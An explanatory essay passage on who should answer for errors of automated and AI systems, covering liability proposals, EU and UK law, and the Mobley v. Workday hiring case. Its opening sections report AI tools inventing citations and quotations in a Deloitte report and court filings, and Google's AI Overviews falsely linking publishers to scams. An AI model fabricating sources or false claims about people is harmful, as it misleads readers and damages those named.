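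The consulting firm Deloitte answered to a client rather than a court for errors in a report. In December 2024, an Australian government department commissioned the firm to review the targeted compliance framework, an automated system of welfare penalties that has since begun to resume. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says that the review, published in July 2025, found widespread problems with the framework. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, then noticed that the review cited papers that did not exist (Newsday, 2025).

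Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, add that the original report contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment and that the corrected version removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes. These errors do not show that the findings about the framework were wrong, but readers could no longer trust a citation without looking it up, which Deloitte's reviewers had apparently not done.

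Lawyers have made the same mistake many times. Voss reports that a public tracker had counted 1,598 American court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for filings that cited 15 non-existent cases and contained eight invented quotations. The rise may partly reflect better detection, and the count depends on how widely lawyers use these tools as well as how often the tools are wrong.

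In these cases, the organisation or professional who passed on the false statement had to answer for it. In 2026, a regional court in Munich instead held liable a company that both develops a model and publishes its answers. The company, Google, shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that some of them falsely linked two local publishers to scams. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words, and notes that the same reasoning could apply to other AI systems that answer questions. Google said it would appeal, according to *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (Tech Times, 2026).

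If the ruling stands, liability would work somewhat like the penalty that Kalai and colleagues want in benchmarks. A company that gains one unit from a right answer and expects to lose nine from a false one should let its model answer only when the answer is at least 90% likely to be right. This holds only for falsehoods that someone discovers and can afford to sue over. The two publishers had businesses to protect, but a person who gets a wrong date or dose from a chatbot may never find out.

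## Who should answer: five proposals and the laws that reflect them

Air Canada, Deloitte and Google had to answer for statements they made in their own names. Many automated decisions about people pass through more organisations before they take effect, so it is harder to say who should answer for a wrong one.

Suppose that Leila asks a bank in Ireland for €10,000 over three years. While she was ill two years ago, her previous lender agreed to let her pause her payments for three months. The bank uses a scoring system from a software firm, whose engineers set it to count agreed pauses as missed payments. The score puts Leila's risk of default at 9%, although a correct count would have put it at 3%, and the bank refuses anyone above 5%. She borrows elsewhere at 15% interest instead of 8%, which costs her about €1,200 more over the three years. (The case and its figures are imaginary.)

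### Many hands and the responsibility gap

At least five people had a part in this refusal. An engineer wrote the line that counts pauses, and a manager at the firm approved the release. The bank's buyers accepted a report on the system's overall accuracy, its head of lending set the 5% threshold, and an employee sent Leila the letter. Several of them could have found the mistake, but each assumed somebody else had checked. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for it.

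Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and described three more obstacles. People treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter that draws on her work, adds that people find it easier to dispute a decision when they can identify who made it.

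In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a further problem. He reasoned that we hold manufacturers responsible for their machines because they can predict and control what the machines do. If a system keeps changing its own rule as it processes new data, its manufacturer may be unable to predict what it does, and then it seems unfair to blame anyone for it.

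Sceptics reply that someone always chose to build the system, buy it or keep it running. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that people's practices determine whether a responsibility gap opens, because people can refuse to release a machine they cannot control, or decide in advance who will answer for it. This reply is more convincing about accountability than about blame, because a bank that causes a harm nobody could have foreseen can owe an explanation without deserving blame.

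Leila's case has no such gap because the engineer could have asked what a payment pause was. Hers is a problem of many hands. Five proposals are meant to solve it by specifying in advance who has to answer.

### Whoever sets the objective records and defends it

The first proposal would require whoever decides what a system should predict to write down that choice and defend it. The record would state the target, what it is supposed to stand for, and how the developer checked that the two match. For the hospital risk score, someone would have had to write that next year's cost stands for the need for care, and support that claim by comparing cost with illness. Writing the record beforehand would also protect a developer whose reasonable choice turned out badly.

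The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to this. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including recruitment and personal credit scoring. Developers of high-risk systems must document their main design choices, including "what the system is designed to optimise for", and their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. Regulators can demand these documents, but the Act does not let an applicant like Leila read them.

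In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) looks for ways to get such information without waiting for legislators, whom she considers reluctant to act. She suggests codes of conduct, statements of a system's likely impact on people, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection is probably the most useful of the three, because companies have an interest in writing flattering impact statements, and an engineer who knows that a statement is false could report it safely.

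A company can describe its objective in a sentence without disclosing any code, though companies may object that their objectives are trade secrets. Louise Hooper, a barrister, urged the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights not to be "hoodwinked" when companies raise trade secrets as a barrier to regulation. She said the public needs to know that a company is using AI, what goes into it, what the company does with it, and whether anyone tests the outputs properly, according to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

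A more serious weakness is that a developer can describe its system's objective honestly and a customer can still use the system for something else. Optum said openly that its model predicted cost. The organisation using a system therefore needs its own record of why the target suits its purpose. Even that record might not have helped Leila, because it is sensible for a lender to predict whether a borrower will fall three months behind, and the fault was in how the engineers counted.

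### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) want organisations to justify much more than the objective. Their paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, is about systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, and then make decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. They describe seven flaws that keep recurring:

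- An accurate prediction may not lead to a helpful action.
- The recorded target may differ from what the organisation cares about.
- The people a system scores may differ from those in its training data.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Adjusting the algorithm cannot fully correct unequal performance between groups.
- The people affected often cannot contest the result.
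- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues illustrate these flaws with eight real systems, including the hospital risk score. Critics usually have to show that a particular system does harm, often without access to its data. Wang and colleagues argue that because the flaws are so common, an organisation that wants to use such a system should bear the burden of proof before using it. Their argument would not have stopped Robodebt, which made no predictions, but it would apply to Leila's loan.

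One objection is that human decisions rarely meet this standard either, since loan officers cannot fully explain their judgments and some are prejudiced. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* answers that this is the wrong comparison, because organisations seldom let one person decide alone about credit, jobs or university places. They use rules, stated reasons and appeals because individual judgment is unreliable and hard to inspect, and software can remove those protections.

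The chapter describes a system that assessed people's eligibility for a state-funded carer. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Leila may have faced a similar obstacle. She could have told a loan officer about her agreement with the previous lender, but an online form may have no box for it.

This is a good argument for giving people reasons and appeals, but it does not show that software should meet a higher standard than the procedure it would replace. Simple rules have matched or beaten experts in most comparisons since the 1920s, so a ban on imperfect scores could leave applicants with something worse. Under a fairer test, the organisation would have to show that its system treats people better than the practical alternatives, including a simple rule and a well-run human procedure. Wisconsin could have applied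 that test by comparing individual scores with its list of struggling schools before showing the scores to counsellors.

Private companies face less legal pressure than governments to justify their decisions. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose work the chapter cites, point out that American companies are often free to decide badly, even arbitrarily, partly because a competitor with better methods should eventually win their customers. Competition works less well as a remedy if most lenders buy the same system, since Leila would then get the same wrong answer wherever she applied.

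### The deploying organisation answers for its decisions

Under the second proposal, the bank would answer for every decision made in its name, whatever produced it. Leila applied to the bank and has probably never heard of the software firm. The bank chose the system, earns money from the loans it makes and could reconsider her application tomorrow. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, takes the same position on public bodies, including when they use tools from outside vendors.

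European data protection law already takes much of this approach. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, for example, but it must then let the person reach a human, put their case and contest the result. The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation for breaches that harm them. Leila would have to show that the bank broke the rules, for instance by using inaccurate data about her, and that this cost her €1,200. She would not have to prove that the bank was careless, because the law presumes fault unless the bank proves it was not responsible.

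The trouble with this proposal is that the organisation may not know why its system reached an answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency gave only a general outline, saying that its method was a trade secret and that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not explain the score because it had never seen the calculation.

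In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore could not avoid the rules by saying that the lender made the decision. This test depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, whereas the newer British one depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court also ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must examine the material and decide what to disclose.

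The SCHUFA ruling helps when an outside agency produces the score. Leila's bank runs the software itself, on its own records, so the ruling would not obviously apply to the software's supplier. Defenders of the second proposal would say the bank should have demanded the necessary information before it signed the contract. A large bank can do that, but a small credit union may have to accept the supplier's terms.

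### The developer answers for defects and unfit data

The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights, which heard Hooper, considers this imbalance a central fault of British law. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, finds that technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less power and money, and are not in the best position to spot risks. The committee wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline for responding has passed without any commitments.

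Simple arithmetic supports the committee. Suppose that the firm sells its system to 40 banks, that each bank wrongly refuses 50 people like Leila a year, and that each refusal costs the person €1,200. If only the banks have to pay, each faces claims of €60,000 a year. An audit that would find the error costs €100,000, so no bank would save money in the first year by ordering one. If the firm had to pay, it would face claims of €2.4 million a year and would have a strong financial reason to do the audit. It could also correct the system for all 40 banks at once.

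In February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked two technology companies who should be responsible when somebody relies on a model's false output and is harmed. According to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that accountability should follow "meaningful control". The mistake might lie in the model, in the way a customer deployed it or on the platform where the output appeared, or a malicious user might have caused it. Rob Sherman of Meta declined to say what the law should be, but thought that a court would have to consider several parties and ask who was best placed to prevent the harm.

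This argument has some merit, because a company that releases a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything its customers will do with it. A bank might, for example, ignore the developer's advice and use a chatbot to judge loan applications. But the committee also thinks that responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm, so the two sides largely agree on the principle and disagree about who has control. In Leila's case, the firm controlled how the system counted payments and the bank controlled the threshold. If she has to find out which of them caused the error before she can claim, she will probably give up. The law could instead let her claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost.

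Two European laws put duties on developers. The AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people it will be used on and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These standards depend on the system's intended purpose, and the Act sets no minimum amount of data. The EU has postponed the rules for uses such as credit and recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design. Developers who break the rules can be fined, but the Act gives Leila no compensation.

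The revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation for damage caused by defective products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company cannot use a contract to escape its liability to the injured person.

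The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. It could help someone hurt by a driverless car or a faulty medical device, but not Leila. For the same reason, it does not cover most of the automated decisions that banks, employers and welfare agencies make about people.

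### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether a vendor can be liable alongside its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the rejections often arrived within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

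The main federal laws against employment discrimination cover employers and their agents. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case in San Francisco, ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be an agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. She also dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. But she let Mobley argue that the software had a disparate impact, meaning it put certain groups at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it to.

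Her reasoning depended on who was deciding. If Mobley's account is right, Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process", because it recommended some applicants and rejected others. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, because the employer alone chose the rule.

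An agent normally works under someone else's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules, which makes this theory harder to apply. Chang answers that employers keep the right to control the software because they can switch off features, audit the results, overrule recommendations or cancel the contract. That argument seems too broad, because a customer can also cancel a contract for spreadsheet software, and that does not make the supplier an agent. The theory depends mostly on the judge's distinction between making decisions and supplying a tool.

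That distinction is hardest to apply when software only recommends and a recruiter decides. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software. Many vendors would meet that test if recruiters behave like the participants in the hiring experiment, who followed even severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

The case has moved slowly in Mobley's favour. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) says Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" for this step. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let a claim proceed that the software screens out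 disabled people by using signs such as gaps in their employment. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she denied Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim.

The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. In September they asked to bring a class action over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the existing age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer's own recruiters and managers choose whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000.

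Workday adds that the applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most applicants would expect those results from both groups. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or roughly eight per 100 applications. To detect discrimination, an expert would have to compare success rates by age or race at employers with and without the features.

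The applicants may struggle to get the records for that comparison. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's claim that the data the applicants obtained do not include ages. It also reports that their expert offered no opinion on what caused the rejections. In May 2026 the court refused to order the release of two key categories of evidence. CDF Labor Law (2026) describes that dispute as being about who must hand over applicant data. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its tools assess only qualifications.

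Vendors warn that this liability would severely damage their industry. Chang replies that recruiters and staffing agencies have faced it for decades, and that vendors and employers can decide by contract who ultimately pays. California adopted a similar rule in October 2025, defining an agent to include anyone who carries out an employer's traditional functions through an automated system. The British committee would be less comfortable relying on contracts, because it thinks powerful developers use them to escape liability. Contracts divide the cost fairly only when both sides can bargain, and Workday, with more than 11,500 customers, may be able to dictate terms to the smaller ones.

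### A named official or executive answers personally

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, and taxpayers bear the cost of compensation from a government, while the people who approved the system may lose nothing. The fourth proposal is to name one senior person for each system before it goes into use. If something went wrong, that person would have to explain it and could face a fine or lose the right to hold such a post. They would therefore have a good reason to ask what a score predicts before approving the system.

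Banking regulators already work this way. After the financial crisis, Britain made senior bank managers personally accountable for the parts of the bank they run, and Ireland has had similar rules since July 2024. British regulators applied theirs after a software failure at TSB locked many customers out of their accounts when the bank moved to a new computer system in 2018. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. He could not blame the supplier, because supervising it was part of his job.

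Naming a person can also produce a scapegoat, a moral crumple zone higher up the organisation. A manager may be accountable for a system that she did not choose, cannot inspect and has no budget to replace. Adensamer and colleagues argue that a person can be responsible for an algorithmic decision only if they know enough to understand and question the system. They warn of a "responsibility vacuum" inside organisations, and helped build Vera, a tool that maps who is responsible for introducing, using and evaluating such software.

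The banking rules partly answer this objection, because a manager who took reasonable steps is not at fault. To answer the rest, organisations would have to give the named person the authority to stop the system. Timing also matters. By the time the Australian commission found that two officials had acted corruptly over Robodebt, both had retired.

### Compensation without proof of fault

Under the fifth proposal, a person harmed by an automated decision would receive compensation without having to prove that anyone was careless. This suits cases involving many people, because the victim would not need to find out which of them made the mistake. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for software producers partly for this reason. British law takes a similar approach to self-driving cars. Under a 2018 act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured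 person and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The EU's product liability rules follow the same principle, although a claimant still has to prove a defect or persuade a court to presume one. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law to help people prove fault in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

It is usually clear that something went wrong in a car crash, but much less clear when a bank refuses a loan. If a bank refuses 100 people who each have a true default risk of 12%, about 88 of them would have repaid. The bank has not wronged those 88, because nobody could have known which ones they were. If it had to compensate them all, it would either lend to people who could not afford the loans or stop lending to that group.

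A workable rule would therefore have to define an error without referring to the outcome. It could cover wrong facts about a person, software that departs from the organisation's stated policy, and decisions that break the law. It would cover Leila's refusal because the system got a fact about her wrong. It might not cover a patient who missed a place because a hospital ranked people by cost, since the software worked as its developer intended and every figure in the file was correct. Defenders of no-fault compensation could add unsuitable targets, but someone would then have to judge whether the target was reasonable, which would bring back much of the argument about fault.

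Organisations may also come to treat compensation as a running cost. If an insurer pays every claim quickly, a bank may never have to find out why its system failed. The insurer could raise premiums after repeated claims, but if errors are rare, the increase might be too small for the bank to notice.

### Leila's refusal under each proposal

The table applies each proposal to Leila on its own, as if it were the only rule.

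| Who answers | Who pays Leila's €1,200 | Who explains | Who must change the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever set the objective | Nobody | The firm explains the target, and the bank explains why it suits its loans | The firm, but only if it cannot defend the target |
| The deploying organisation | The bank | The bank, with whatever the firm will tell it | The bank, by getting a correction or dropping the software |
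| The developer | The firm, if the law covers financial loss | The firm | The firm, for all 40 banks |
| A named executive | Nobody, though the head of lending may pay a fine | The head of lending | The head of lending, within the bank |
| Whoever the law names, without proof of fault | The bank or its insurer | Possibly nobody | Nobody, though repeated claims make a correction worthwhile |

Leila's best option in December 2026 would be to claim against the bank under the GDPR, which largely follows the second proposal. She could also make the bank correct her record. The Irish regulator could question the head of lending, but that would not get Leila any money.

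Even if the bank pays her, the error could remain in the software at the other 39 banks. The firm would have a financial reason to correct it only if the bank could recover the €1,200 from the firm, which would depend on what the firm had put in the contract.
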